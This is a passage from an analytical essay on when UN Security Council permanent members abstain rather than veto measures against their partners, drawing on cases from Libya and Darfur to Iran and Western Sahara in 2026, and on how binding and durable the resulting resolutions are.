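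Regional opinion does not explain the difference either. Russia had treated the Arab League's request over Libya as a source of legitimacy, but when the League imposed sanctions on Syria and sharply criticised Assad, Russia rejected its position. *Russia's policy on the Syria crisis*, from International Affairs at LSE, describes protests outside Russian embassies in several Arab countries and damage to Russia's reputation across the region. A regional request may have been necessary for Russia to abstain on Libya, but it was not sufficient when Russia wanted to keep a government in power.

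According to Allison, Putin's return to the presidency in May 2012 hardened the Russian position. The first two vetoes came while Medvedev was still president, so the change of leader cannot fully explain them. It may have contributed, because Putin had announced by October 2011 that he would run again.

China's votes are harder to reconcile with the claim that Libya closed this route. China abstained on Libya and made much the same complaints afterwards, but Russia cast eighteen vetoes on Syria and China did not join it in eight of them. Mark Katz, writing for Al-Monitor after the second veto, doubted that China would have voted against the draft if Russia had merely abstained. If he is right, China was following Russia more than applying a lesson from Libya. China's votes are also limited evidence, because it could abstain safely when it knew that Russia would veto the draft.

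Russia kept cooperating on the uprisings and on Libya itself. In October 2011 the Council adopted resolution 2014 on Yemen, and Russia presented the international response there as a model for Syria. The Council also unanimously adopted Russia's proposed resolution on stopping the spread of Libyan weapons. In December Churkin wanted an investigation of civilian deaths from NATO's bombing, but he also praised the Council's cooperation on other Arab crises, according to a United Nations report of his press conference. In April 2012 Russia supported sending observers to Syria. In 2018 it and China abstained on the arms embargo against South Sudan.

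Russia therefore still let through some measures that it disliked after Libya. But Libya probably made it less willing to accept a loosely worded authorisation of force, and more suspicious of milder texts that might lead to one. The South Sudan embargo is not evidence against this, because an embargo cannot turn into an air campaign without another vote. Libya's effect on Russia's Syria votes is impossible to isolate. Between March and October Russia gained a grievance about the Libya mandate, but the Council had also moved from Libya, which Russia hardly needed, to Syria, which Russia was arming. The later vetoes are even weaker evidence of Libya's effect, because from September 2015 Russian aircraft were fighting on Assad's side, which gave Russia a direct military reason to protect him.

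### How far Libya was a partner

Qadhafi's relations with China were poor. In 2006 his son invited Taiwan's president, who stopped in Libya that year. Qadhafi then sent only a deputy minister to a summit in Beijing that most African leaders attended. In 2009 his foreign minister accused China of invading Africa and betraying its African friends. In February 2011 Qadhafi publicly compared his own crackdown to China's suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989, a subject the Chinese government did not want raised. Sun concludes that China had little reason to protect Libya beyond the fact that it was a sovereign state.

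A Hudson Institute commentary disagrees in part, saying that China strongly supported Qadhafi when the unrest began and would have preferred to veto the resolution. Both claims may be true even if Libya was not a partner, since China usually favours existing governments over rebels and had large contracts to protect. If China did want to veto, its abstention shows that diplomatic pressure can overcome a general dislike of intervention, but not that the same pressure would overcome a commitment to a particular government.

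Russia sold weapons to Libya and had energy interests there, but OSW mentions no security commitment and thought Russia had concluded that Qadhafi was unlikely to last. Neither China nor Russia usually protected Libya at the UN or relied on it for security. Both had voted for sanctions against Libya's leaders three weeks before they abstained on the use of force. The abstentions show that a permanent member may let the Council authorise force against a government with which it does business, at least when that government has lost its neighbours' support. They are weak evidence of what China or Russia would do for an ally. The draft resolutions on Syria, which asked for much less than resolution 1973, suggest that either would use its veto.

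## The case that a permanent member will abstain when a partner is the target

Several votes are a better test than Libya of whether a permanent member will let the Council act against its own partner. China abstained in 2005 when the Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court without Sudan's consent. The United States abstained on Israeli settlements in 2016, and China and Russia abstained on Myanmar in 2022 and on Iran in March 2026. The usual explanation is strategic abstention, in which a permanent member dislikes a measure but lets it pass because a veto would harm its interests more.

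### Why abstaining can cost less than a veto

A permanent member that vetoes a measure against its partner takes the blame for blocking it. It may be isolated on the Council, and it annoys the governments that asked for the measure. Those governments are often the partner's neighbours, and the permanent member may want good relations with them too.

Since 2022 a veto, unlike an abstention, has also led to a debate in the General Assembly. Under resolution 76/262, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 April 2022, its president must call a meeting within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency special session on the same situation. The member that cast the veto gets priority on the list of speakers, according to Security Council Report, and although it does not have to explain its vote, every such member has chosen to speak. The Assembly had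 debated vetoes under this rule thirteen times by the end of 2025, starting with the veto that China and Russia cast on North Korea in May 2022.

The prospect of a General Assembly debate has probably not deterred many vetoes. Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Many American vetoes concern Israel and the Palestinians, a subject the Assembly often debates anyway. The rule dates from 2022, so it also cannot explain earlier abstentions.

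Abstaining has drawbacks too. It lets the measure take effect, which may hurt the permanent member as well as its partner, for example by ending arms sales between them. The partner may also start to doubt that it can rely on the permanent member. A vote in favour would earn some goodwill from the sponsors, but it would anger the partner more than an abstention would, because the permanent member would have endorsed the measure.

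Suppose a permanent member is deciding how to vote on an arms embargo against its partner. The scores below are invented, and a higher total is worse for the member.

| | Veto | Abstain | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for blocking | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm from the embargo | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Partner's anger | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Goodwill from sponsors | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total cost | 6 | 4 | 6 |

A permanent member will abstain rather than veto a measure against a partner whenever the blame for blocking it would outweigh the harm from the measure and the partner's anger combined.

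The sponsors can change these numbers. If they persuade the partner's neighbours to co-sponsor the draft, the blame for a veto might rise from 6 to 8. If they replace the embargo with a condemnation, the harm might fall from 3 to 1. But if they also authorise force and the harm rises to 8, the total against abstaining is 9 and the permanent member vetoes.

If another permanent member is certain to veto, the embargo never takes effect, so abstaining costs only the 1 for the partner's anger.

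Nobody can observe the real scores, so anyone can make the explanation fit any abstention by deciding afterwards that a veto would have been worse for the permanent member. A fair test has to rely on what people could see before the vote, such as what the draft would do, where the partner's neighbours stood, how close the partner was to the permanent member, and whether another permanent member was ready to veto.

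### Darfur and Yemen

On 31 March 2005 the Council adopted resolution 1593, which referred the situation in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the International Criminal Court. The record of the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005) shows 11 votes in favour and none against, with Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstaining.

China was the largest foreign investor in Sudan's oil industry. Its representative, Wang Guangya, said that China would prefer Sudan's own courts to try the suspects, and that a panel proposed on behalf of the African Union might be another alternative. He opposed a referral without the Sudanese government's agreement. He also said China would find it "difficult to endorse" the Council authorising the Court to act against the will of states that had not joined the Court.

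The sponsors made their main concessions to the United States, which wanted those responsible for the crimes in Darfur punished but objected to the Court. At its request, the Council exempted people supporting UN or African Union operations in Sudan from the Court's jurisdiction if they came from a state other than Sudan that had not joined the Court. The Council also recognised that the UN would not pay for the referral. The exemption would also cover any Chinese peacekeepers in Sudan, because China had not joined the Court either. But Wang got neither of the alternatives he had suggested.

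African states were divided over the referral. Algeria's representative complained that Council members had declined to study the African Union proposal in depth, while Benin and Tanzania voted in favour. China therefore let the measure pass without the kind of regional request it later cited over Libya. But China would have had to cast a veto alone, since Russia voted in favour and the United States had decided not to oppose the text. The referral also did limited immediate harm to Sudan's government, because the Court has no police force to make arrests.

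China had allowed another measure against Sudan two days earlier. A UN (2005) summary reports that the Council, acting under Chapter VII, imposed a travel ban and an asset freeze on people who obstructed peace in Darfur. The vote was 12-0, with Algeria, China and Russia abstaining. The Council was still extending these sanctions in September 2026, according to Security Council Report's running list, *UN Security Council Resolutions*.

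Ten years later, Russia abstained and let the Council impose sanctions in Yemen. The Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran, had taken control of most of the country, and a Saudi-led coalition had intervened against them. Resolution 2216, adopted 14-0-1 on 14 April 2015, demanded that the Houthis leave the areas they had seized and give up captured weapons. It also imposed an arms embargo on them and on forces loyal to former president Ali Abdullah Saleh, and froze the assets of the Houthi leader and Saleh's son.

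Jordan and the Gulf Arab states drafted the resolution, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Abstains From UN Vote Targeting Yemen Houthis* (2015). At the UN Security Council's *7426th meeting* (2015), Russia's Vitaly Churkin said that the sponsors had refused to demand a prompt ceasefire from all sides. Russia had also wanted a comprehensive arms embargo, and Churkin warned that nobody should use the resolution to escalate the war. The sponsors strengthened the humanitarian language and mentioned the pauses in fighting that aid agencies had asked for, but Churkin found this part unclear too. Britain's representative nevertheless welcomed the resolution's "unanimous adoption".

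Russia allowed a one-sided Chapter VII measure during an air campaign, four years after it had complained about the same kind of one-sided support in Libya. The vote is only indirect evidence of how a permanent member votes when its own partner is the target, because the Houthis were Iran's partner, not Russia's. But in February 2018 Russia vetoed a British draft on Yemen that criticised Iran for failing to stop missiles from reaching the Houthis.

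### Israeli settlements and Myanmar

The United States had cast 94 vetoes by the end of 2025, most often to block texts it thought would harm Israel. Yet on 23 December 2016 it abstained on resolution 2334, which passed with the votes of the other 14 members. According to the UN's *Israel’s Settlements Have No Legal Validity, Constitute Flagrant Violation of International Law* (2016), the Council demanded that Israel immediately stop all settlement activity in occupied Palestinian territory, including East Jerusalem. The Council also asked other states to distinguish in their dealings between Israel and the territory it had occupied since 1967.

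Samantha Power, the American ambassador, said that the United States had not voted for resolution 2334 because the UN was biased against Israel and the text focused too narrowly on settlements. She also said that the United States would not have let the resolution pass if it had not addressed terrorism and incitement to violence. In a passage reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *United States explanation of vote*, she said that the United States had always promised to block any resolution that it thought would undermine Israel's security or impose an outcome on the conflict. Resolution 2334 did neither, and it contained no sanctions.

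The US abstention in 2016 is the clearest case of a permanent member abstaining when a close partner was the target, but it is less clear that the United States would do it again in similar circumstances. Jewish News' *Anti-settlement resolution passes at UN as America abstains* points out that the same administration vetoed a similar draft on settlements in 2011. Power's reasons for abstaining in 2016 included a sharp rise in the number of settlers and a bill in Israel's parliament to legalise most of their outposts. But abstaining also carried much less political risk for President Obama in 2016, when he had less than a month left in office, than in 2011, when he still had to seek re-election. The United States abstained again in March 2024 on resolution 2728, about a ceasefire in Gaza, but it cast two more vetoes over the war there in 2025.

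China and Russia also moved from vetoing to abstaining on Myanmar. They vetoed a draft resolution on the country in January 2007. The military seized power in February 2021 after overturning an election result, and on 21 December 2022 the Council adopted resolution 2669 by 12-0-3, with China, India and Russia abstaining. The Diplomat's *UN Security Council Adopts Rare Resolution on Myanmar* (2022) calls it the first on the country in more than seven decades. The Council demanded an immediate end to the violence and urged the military to free all arbitrarily detained prisoners, including the elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi.

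Britain had negotiated the text for many weeks with Council members and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and built the draft around ASEAN's peace plan, the Five-Point Consensus. According to a UN (2022) summary of the meeting, some supporters of the resolution wanted it to go further. The United States wanted the Council to call for the military to face justice and to take account of the General Assembly's support for an arms embargo. Ireland and Mexico also regretted that the resolution did not address arms. China and Russia were the military's main arms suppliers, so an embargo would have hurt them directly.

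The Special Advisory Council for Myanmar, a group of independent experts, complained in *UN Security Council Resolution on Myanmar Welcome but Weak* (2022) that the resolution did not blame the military for its atrocities or mention any further measures. These omissions presumably made it easier for China and Russia to abstain.

Zhang Jun, the Chinese representative, said the text was unbalanced and that a presidential statement, which is less formal and needs the agreement of all members, would have been better. Russia's representative said Myanmar was no threat to international peace, but that Russia had decided not to block the resolution. Both governments had made the same argument about international peace when they vetoed the 2007 draft. The text and ASEAN's involvement had changed more since then than the two governments' legal position.

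Courtney Fung explains China's vote on Libya by its concern for its standing with both the other great powers and regional organisations, and this explanation fits the present case well. A government could also have ordinary doubts about the resolution. When India abstained, its representative said that quiet diplomacy would work better and that a resolution might harden the parties' positions.

### Gaza in 2025 and Iran in 2026

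On 17 November 2025 the Council adopted resolution 2803, a United States draft to carry out President Trump's plan for Gaza. The resolution welcomed a Board of Peace to oversee the territory and authorised an International Stabilization Force. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained.

Before the vote, there were concerns that Russia might veto the American text (UN Geneva, *Security Council LIVE*, 2025), and Russia had presented a competing draft (China Daily, 2025). China called the American text "vague and unclear" about the board and the force, according to the UN's meeting summary (2025). Russia's representative said that the text did not reflect the two-state solution and that the force could become a party to the conflict because of its tasks. Both countries had made similar complaints about unanswered questions before the Libya campaign.

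Arab and Muslim governments had publicly endorsed the resolution, so by vetoing it China or Russia would have blocked a plan that the region wanted. The mandate also had limits that the Libya mandate lacked. It expires on 31 December 2027 unless the Council decides otherwise, and the Council asked the board for a progress report every six months. The vote is evidence that China and Russia may abstain when a veto would offend the region, even if the measure involves an armed force. But neither was protecting a partner state, so the vote does not show what they would do if the force were going to a partner's territory against the partner's will.

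The Iran vote is a better test. China bought most of Iran's exported oil, and Russia had signed a partnership treaty with Iran in 2025. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which then struck American bases and other targets in the Gulf states. On 11 March the Council adopted resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks on seven Arab states as a breach of international law and demanded that they stop immediately (Mishra 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*).

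Bahrain had introduced the text for the Gulf states and Jordan. The Center for Israel Education (2026) puts the number of co-sponsors at 135, a record. With so many co-sponsors, a veto would have done unusual diplomatic damage to China or Russia, and it would have offended Gulf governments with which both wanted good relations.

The sponsors seem to have conceded little. AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reports that China and Russia were angry that the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the text did not reflect the root cause of the conflict and that China therefore "had no choice but to abstain". Russia put forward its own draft, which told all parties to stop fighting but did not name them. It failed with four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions.

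Resolution 2817 imposed no sanctions on Iran and did it little harm. By an emergency meeting that summer, Bahrain had counted 808 attacks on its territory since the war began and was still calling on Iran to comply, according to the UN's *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge* (2026). Even so, China and Russia had let the Council condemn a partner during a war with the United States without mentioning the American attack that began it.

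China and Russia vetoed a later resolution rather than abstain again. Bahrain had proposed it to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had largely closed and through which much of the world's oil leaves the Gulf. AFP's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that the Gulf states had wanted permission to use force but removed it from the draft. The final text would have encouraged states to deter interference with shipping. On 7 April, eleven members voted for it, two abstained, and China and Russia voted against it.

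The vetoed Hormuz draft had the same target and regional sponsor as resolution 2817, and the votes were less than four weeks apart. Daily Sabah's *Russia, China veto UN resolution aimed at reopening Hormuz strait* (2026) reports that the text was weakened repeatedly in the hope that China and Russia would abstain, so diplomats who knew the details misjudged what would get the two to do so.

Timing is one likely reason for the veto. The vote took place only hours before President Trump's deadline for Iran to open the strait or face attacks on its power plants and bridges. China and Russia may have feared that the United States would use even a mild text about deterrence to justify those attacks. If so, the harm they feared went well beyond what the draft said, and the sponsors could not have removed it by cutting more of the text.

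### How often permanent members abstain and veto

Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments from the UN's founding to the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. The remaining two were cast in private, and the members that cast them are not named in the official communiqués. France and Britain have not used the veto since December 1989.

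Vetoes have become more common. Permanent members vetoed 30 drafts from 1990 to 2014, or 1.2 a year, and 37 from 2015 to 2024, or 3.7 a year. In 2024 Russia cast four vetoes, the United States three and China one. The total fell to four in 2025, two by the United States and two by Russia. The UN's annual *Highlights of Security Council Practice* describes this as the lowest level since 2021.

The Council has also been adopting a larger share of its resolutions without unanimity. In 2018, nine of the 54 resolutions (about 17 per cent) received fewer than fifteen votes, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics*. In 2025 the share was 39 per cent, according to Security Council Report's *Annual Report 2025*. These figures include resolutions on which only elected members withheld their support, so the share on which a permanent member abstained can be no higher.

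The first nine months of 2026 give a more direct comparison. The Council adopted eighteen resolutions between 14 January and 29 September, numbered 2812 to 2829. China and Russia both abstained on at least five of them:

- resolution 2817 on Iran's attacks;
- the renewal of the UN mission in South Sudan;
- the renewal of sanctions on South Sudan;
- reports on Houthi attacks on shipping;
- the renewal of the force fighting gangs in Haiti.

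The five resolutions show that China and Russia routinely abstain on measures they dislike, although they vetoed the Hormuz draft together over the same months. Only the resolution on Iran was clearly directed at a partner state. On the other four, they mostly tolerated missions and sanctions in countries that neither has much reason to defend.

China's record also shows how much it dislikes vetoing alone. It cast fifteen vetoes between 2007 and the end of 2025, all of them together with Russia, whereas Russia and the United States have both been much readier to veto alone. From 2016 to 2025, China abstained on several drafts that Russia vetoed alone, including drafts on Syria, North Korea, Mali and Yemen. Those abstentions did not let any measure pass, but the absence of a lone Chinese veto since 2007 suggests that a measure against one of China's partners has a fair chance if Russia does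 not block it.

### What separates the abstentions from the vetoes

The table includes three vetoes that protected partners, because looking only at abstentions would make any condition they share seem important. "Measures" here means sanctions, authorised force or a referral to a court.

| Draft | Position of neighbours | Measures in the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur, 2005 | Divided, with a rival African Union proposal | Referral to the International Criminal Court | China abstained |
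| Israeli settlements, 2016 | Arab states in favour | None | United States abstained |
| Myanmar, 2022 | ASEAN's plan was the basis of the text | None | China and Russia abstained |
| Iran's attacks, March 2026 | Gulf states and Jordan wrote it | None | China and Russia abstained |
| Syria, February 2012 | Arab League critical of Assad | None | China and Russia vetoed |
| North Korea, May 2022 | Japan and South Korea in favour | Tighter sanctions | China and Russia vetoed |
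| Strait of Hormuz, April 2026 | Gulf states wrote it | None, after the sponsors removed force | China and Russia vetoed |

Support from the partner's neighbours makes an abstention more likely but does not guarantee one. The Gulf states backed both texts on Iran in 2026, but only the first succeeded. Darfur shows that a permanent member may abstain even when the region is divided.

Leaving sanctions and force out of a text also helps, but it doesn't guarantee an abstention. Three of the four abstentions were on texts without them, and so were two of the three vetoes. The votes may have depended on what the permanent member expected to happen next. After the abstentions, the governments of Sudan, Israel, Myanmar and Iran could carry on much as before, at least for a time. By contrast, Russia feared another foreign-backed change of regime in Syria, and an American attack was hours away when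 the Council voted on Hormuz. This explanation fits the seven votes reasonably well, but the sample is small, and it is easy to find a pattern when the results are already known.

The voting record is also biased. A permanent member can tell sponsors privately that it will veto a draft, and they may then weaken the text or never bring it to a vote. Diplomats call this a pocket veto. A count of public votes leaves out these threats, so it makes permanent members look more willing to let the Council act against their partners than they are. China and Russia abstained on Resolution 2669, for instance, but the embargo that several members wanted never reached a vote.

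## The case that abstentions yield weak and short-lived decisions

A sceptic can accept that permanent members sometimes let the Council act against their partners and still think the resulting decisions are worth little. The member that abstained may say the resolution is not binding, or veto its renewal a year later. The sponsors may already have cut the text to avoid a veto, and the abstaining member may do little to carry out the rest.

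### Whether the decision binds anyone

Article 25 of the Charter obliges UN members to carry out the Council's "decisions", but they may lawfully ignore its recommendations. Some governments argue that only Chapter VII measures are binding. If they are right, a permanent member can abstain on a resolution adopted outside Chapter VII and treat it as advice.

The International Court of Justice rejected the view that Article 25 covers only enforcement decisions in paragraphs 108 to 116 of the Namibia opinion. In resolution 276, the Council had declared South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal and "called upon" states to avoid dealings with South Africa that were inconsistent with that declaration. The Court had to decide whether such mild words created a duty. It reasoned that Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions in general and appears beside Article 24, on the Council's powers, rather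 than in Chapter VII, on enforcement. It also reasoned that Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered only enforcement decisions, because Articles 48 and 49 already require members to carry those out.

The Court said that whether a resolution binds depends on its terms, the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and any other helpful circumstances. In an earlier resolution on Namibia, the Council had mentioned its responsibility to secure compliance with Article 25. The Court concluded that the main paragraphs of resolution 276 bound all UN members, including the one that began "Calls upon". It added that members must comply with a decision even if they voted against it. It did not mention abstention at this point, but a member that abstained can hardly have a better excuse for not complying than one that voted no.

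France and Britain, which had abstained on resolution 276, did not accept this reading of Article 25. They abstained again in October 1971, when the Council welcomed the opinion in resolution 301.

The disagreement returned on 25 March 2024, when the Council adopted resolution 2728 on Gaza by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The resolution demanded an immediate ceasefire for Ramadan, which had about two weeks left, and the immediate release of all hostages. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called it "nonbinding", and officials in Washington repeated this. Zhang Jun of China and Pedro Comissário of Mozambique said that Council resolutions are binding. Mozambique was one of the ten elected members that had proposed the text. A UN spokesman said that the Council's resolutions are international law. South Korea's ambassador took a position in between, saying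 that the resolution was not explicitly coercive under Chapter VII but reflected an international consensus.

Under the Court's test, both sides put their case too broadly. Neither the lack of a reference to Chapter VII nor the Council's adoption of the text settles whether it is binding. Rosalyn Higgins, who later became President of the Court, argued in a 1972 article on the Namibia opinion that binding force depends on whether the Council meant to decide or to recommend. "Demands" is stronger than the "calls upon" that was enough in 1971. But the Council did not use the word "decides" in the paragraph on the ceasefire and the hostages, it did not cite Article 25, and a permanent member announced at the meeting that it did not regard the text as binding. The demand for a ceasefire probably did bind Israel, but a government that wanted to deny this had a respectable argument, and the fighting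 continued through Ramadan.

The American abstention did not itself create this doubt, because the resolution would have been no clearer if the United States had voted in favour and said the same thing. But sponsors often soften a text to get an abstention. Shortly before the vote on resolution 2728, its sponsors changed "permanent" ceasefire to "lasting" ceasefire, and Russia tried unsuccessfully to restore the original word. Sponsors who want to avoid an argument about legal force can cite Chapter VII and write "decides", as they did for the arms embargo on South Sudan, on which China and Russia abstained.

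### Western Sahara and the risk at renewal

The Council gives most missions and many sanctions a fixed term, often a year. A permanent member that abstained on the last renewal can veto the next one, and the measure then expires.

The UN mission in Western Sahara (MINURSO) ended this way in 2026. The Council had extended it for a year on 31 October 2025, when China, Pakistan and Russia abstained and Algeria did not participate (UN Security Council, *10030th meeting*, 2025). On 30 October 2026 a new American draft won eleven votes, the same number as in 2025, but Russia voted against it. *Lo que revelaron las intervenciones en el Consejo de Seguridad* (Observer, 2026), an account on a Spanish campaign site, reports that China abstained again and thought the draft pushed one party towards a predetermined result.

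The 2025 text called for negotiations "taking as basis" Morocco's plan for autonomy, but it also encouraged the parties to submit their own ideas. It kept the mission as it was and asked for a review of the mission's mandate within six months. The 2026 draft, by contrast, would have made autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only basis for talks and ended the mission's link to a referendum.

Accounts of the rest of the draft differ. Lederer reported that it would have closed the peacekeeping mission in April 2027, replaced it with a political one and affirmed that autonomy was "the only feasible solution". *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions, leaving MINURSO’s future uncertain*, published by the campaign group Western Sahara Resource Watch, describes a draft that would have extended the mission to 31 October 2027 under a new name without the word "Referendum". That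 version included possible cuts in uniformed staff and called autonomy the "most feasible" solution. In both accounts, the United States was asking for much more than Russia had tolerated the year before.

Russia's own draft, which would simply have extended the mandate, then failed too. *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General had confirmed the mission would end after 35 years. In early November, *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the mission was about to start sending staff home and closing a dozen facilities. Morocco's royal palace declared the UN political process suspended.

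The abstention gave the sponsors only twelve months. But Russia offered to let the mission continue on a neutral text, which the United States and most of the Council would not support, so it had not simply changed its mind about a measure it had let through. According to Western Sahara Resource Watch, Russia had been abstaining on these renewals since 2018, so it had tolerated them for years while the texts changed more slowly. The Council has likewise renewed the South Sudan sanctions each time they came up since China and Russia abstained on the embargo in 2018.

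The United States kept some of what it had gained in 2025 despite the veto. Resolution 2797, which refers to Morocco's plan as the basis for talks, remains in force, and Russia cannot repeal it alone. Even the failed draft had some diplomatic value for its supporters. Observer reports that Britain's representative wanted future negotiations to use it as a reference because eleven members had voted for it.

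### Iran's sanctions and the panel that monitored them

On 17 September 2026 China and Russia vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate of a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, Reuters). The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September.

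The panel had a legal mandate but no members. The Secretary-General had proposed experts, but Council members had to agree on them by consensus and never did, so nobody had done the monitoring for a year. The vetoes ended the mandate and made it harder to create a working panel, because agreement on names would no longer be enough without a new resolution.

Besides objecting to the panel, Russia said the sanctions themselves had no legal basis. The Council had lifted them in resolution 2231, after the 2015 nuclear deal, but had included a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback. France, Germany and Britain used it, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. Russia called this illegal and said resolution 2231 had expired that October, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

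The vetoes are poor evidence that abstentions in particular do not last. China and Russia voted in favour of resolution 1929, which created the panel in 2010. The Council created a similar panel for North Korea unanimously in 2009, and Russia ended it with a veto in March 2024. Permanent members can go back on a vote in favour as easily as on an abstention. In all these cases, the decision was vulnerable because it had an expiry date.

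The sanctions on Iran have no such date. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions, including the freeze on Iranian assets abroad and the ban on arms deals, were still in effect after the vetoes. China and Russia could block the panel's renewal but could not make the Council lift the sanctions.

### Why a measure without an end date is hard to remove

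If the Council sets no end date, a measure normally stays in force until the Council adopts a resolution ending it. That resolution also needs nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member can keep the measure in place. David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

Caron was writing three years after the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, following the invasion of Kuwait. The sanctions had no end date, so the United States or Britain could block their removal even if the other thirteen members wanted it. Caron thought that letting one state prolong a measure the rest no longer supported damaged the Council's legitimacy. As one remedy, he suggested writing a different voting rule for termination into the original resolution. By the late 1990s China, France and Russia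 were pressing for relief, but the general trade sanctions lasted until May 2003.

The reverse veto makes the first vote much more serious for a permanent member that abstains, because any other permanent member can later block repeal. In November 1990 China abstained when the Council authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The authorisation had no end date, like the later one for Libya. In 2003 the United States and Britain cited the 1990 resolution as part of their legal case for invading Iraq, although China opposed the invasion. Their argument was widely disputed, but they could make it because the Council had never repealed the resolution.

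The negotiators of the Iran deal deliberately used the same rule. Under resolution 2231, if a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to *continue* the relief. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, so in 2015 China and Russia gave up any sure way to block the return of sanctions. In September 2025 the draft to continue the relief received only four votes, so no veto was needed to defeat it.

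The effect of a deadlock therefore depends on what the Council wrote in the first place.

| Measure | End date | If the Council cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Mission in Western Sahara | 31 October 2026 | It ended |
| Panel monitoring sanctions on Iran | 26 September 2026 | Its mandate ended |
| Sanctions on Iran | None | They stay in force |
| Sanctions on South Sudan | May 2027, after a one-year renewal | They would end |
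| Stabilization force in Gaza | 31 December 2027 | Its authorisation would end |

This is a good answer to the claim that abstentions produce short-lived decisions, but it applies only if the abstaining member accepts an open-ended text. That member has good reason to ask for an end date, and it can threaten a veto until it gets one. Sponsors may then have to accept the end date or see the measure fail. A measure that must be renewed every year can still be useful, since an arms embargo stops lawful deliveries while it is in force. But the target government may decide to wait, knowing that the member protecting it will get another vote within a year.

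### Drafts that never reach a vote

The pocket veto, a private threat that keeps a draft from a vote, makes it hard to tell how often permanent members give way. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that sponsors want the Council to act against a permanent member's partners in twenty cases. The member threatens to veto twelve of the drafts. The sponsors drop ten of those and put the other two to a vote, and the member vetoes both. It abstains on the remaining eight, but on five of them only after the sponsors have weakened the text.

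In this example, the permanent member let the Council act in eight cases out of twenty, or 40 per cent, and accepted what the sponsors first wanted in only three, or 15 per cent. The public record would show only the ten cases that reached a vote, and because the member abstained in eight of them, it would seem to have given way 80 per cent of the time. Nobody has the real figures, because governments rarely announce the drafts they abandon.

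On 22 October 2025, nine days before the vote, the United States circulated its first draft of a resolution on Western Sahara. According to Security Council Report's *Western Sahara* (2025), the draft would have renewed the UN mission for only three months, to put pressure on the parties, and asked the Secretary-General how to transform or close the mission. Several Council members wanted a longer renewal and thought the text favoured Morocco.

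The next version provided for six months and the final one for twelve. The United States also removed a description of Morocco's plan as the most serious, credible and realistic solution. It cut a reference to President Trump's call to treat the plan as the only framework for talks, apparently because three members objected. An earlier version had called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty "the most feasible solution", but the final text said that genuine autonomy "could represent a most feasible outcome".

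Russia's representative, Vassily Nebenzia, said after the vote that late compromises had averted a "negative outcome", which suggests Russia might have vetoed an earlier version. Algeria acknowledged substantial improvements, but Pakistan's representative said that three rounds of drafting in a week had not changed the substance.

Pakistan's complaint is also some evidence against the sceptics' view, since the resolution's opponents would have had little left to object to if the changes had removed its substance. The Council still moved towards Morocco's position, and the mission got the full year that the Secretary-General had recommended. Sponsors lose something in every negotiation, even over texts that pass unanimously, so a fair assessment depends on whether the important parts of the first draft remained in the final one.

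At its next meeting, the Council took more away from a mission in Colombia. It renewed the mission for a year but ended its expanded role in monitoring ceasefires, according to the United Nations' *10031st Meeting (PM)* (2025). Russia and the United States abstained even on this narrower mandate.

The record can also make permanent members look more obstructive than they are, because sponsors sometimes want a public veto. Before the vote on the Iran panel, China and Russia urged the United States not to bring the draft forward, and Nebenzia accused it of choosing confrontation. Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, said the vetoes had not surprised her government. Such votes add to the veto count but are little evidence of what the permanent member would accept in a serious negotiation.

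No one can calculate how far these two distortions cancel out, so claims about rates of abstention are weak on both sides of the argument. Individual votes are more useful when the drafting has been publicly described, as it has for Western Sahara.

### Whether an abstaining member carries out the measure

Permanent members keep a good deal of influence after a resolution passes. Each set of UN sanctions normally has a committee of all fifteen Council members, which decides by consensus. A member that abstained can use the committee to block additions to the sanctions list or, as with Iran, the appointment of experts. Locetta said members had also delayed or refused expert appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic, to stop reports that might implicate them. The United States has its own reasons for making this claim, but the empty Iran panel shows the tactic works.

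The Darfur arms embargo provides some evidence of how a member behaves after abstaining. China abstained in 2004 when the Council banned arms supplies to armed groups in Darfur, and the Council extended the ban to the Sudanese government's forces there the next year. In 2010 UN experts reported finding Chinese-made ammunition in the region. China objected to the report and abstained when the Council renewed the experts' mandate that October. The experts' finding suggests that China had not done much to find out where its exports went, but it did not prove that China had broken the embargo, because China could lawfully sell ammunition to Sudan for use elsewhere.

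China also received Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in June 2011, while the International Criminal Court sought his arrest on charges arising from the referral that China had allowed by abstaining. China broke no obligation, since it had not joined the Court and the Council had only urged states outside the Court to cooperate. Several African governments that had joined, and so had a duty to arrest Bashir, also let him visit and leave.

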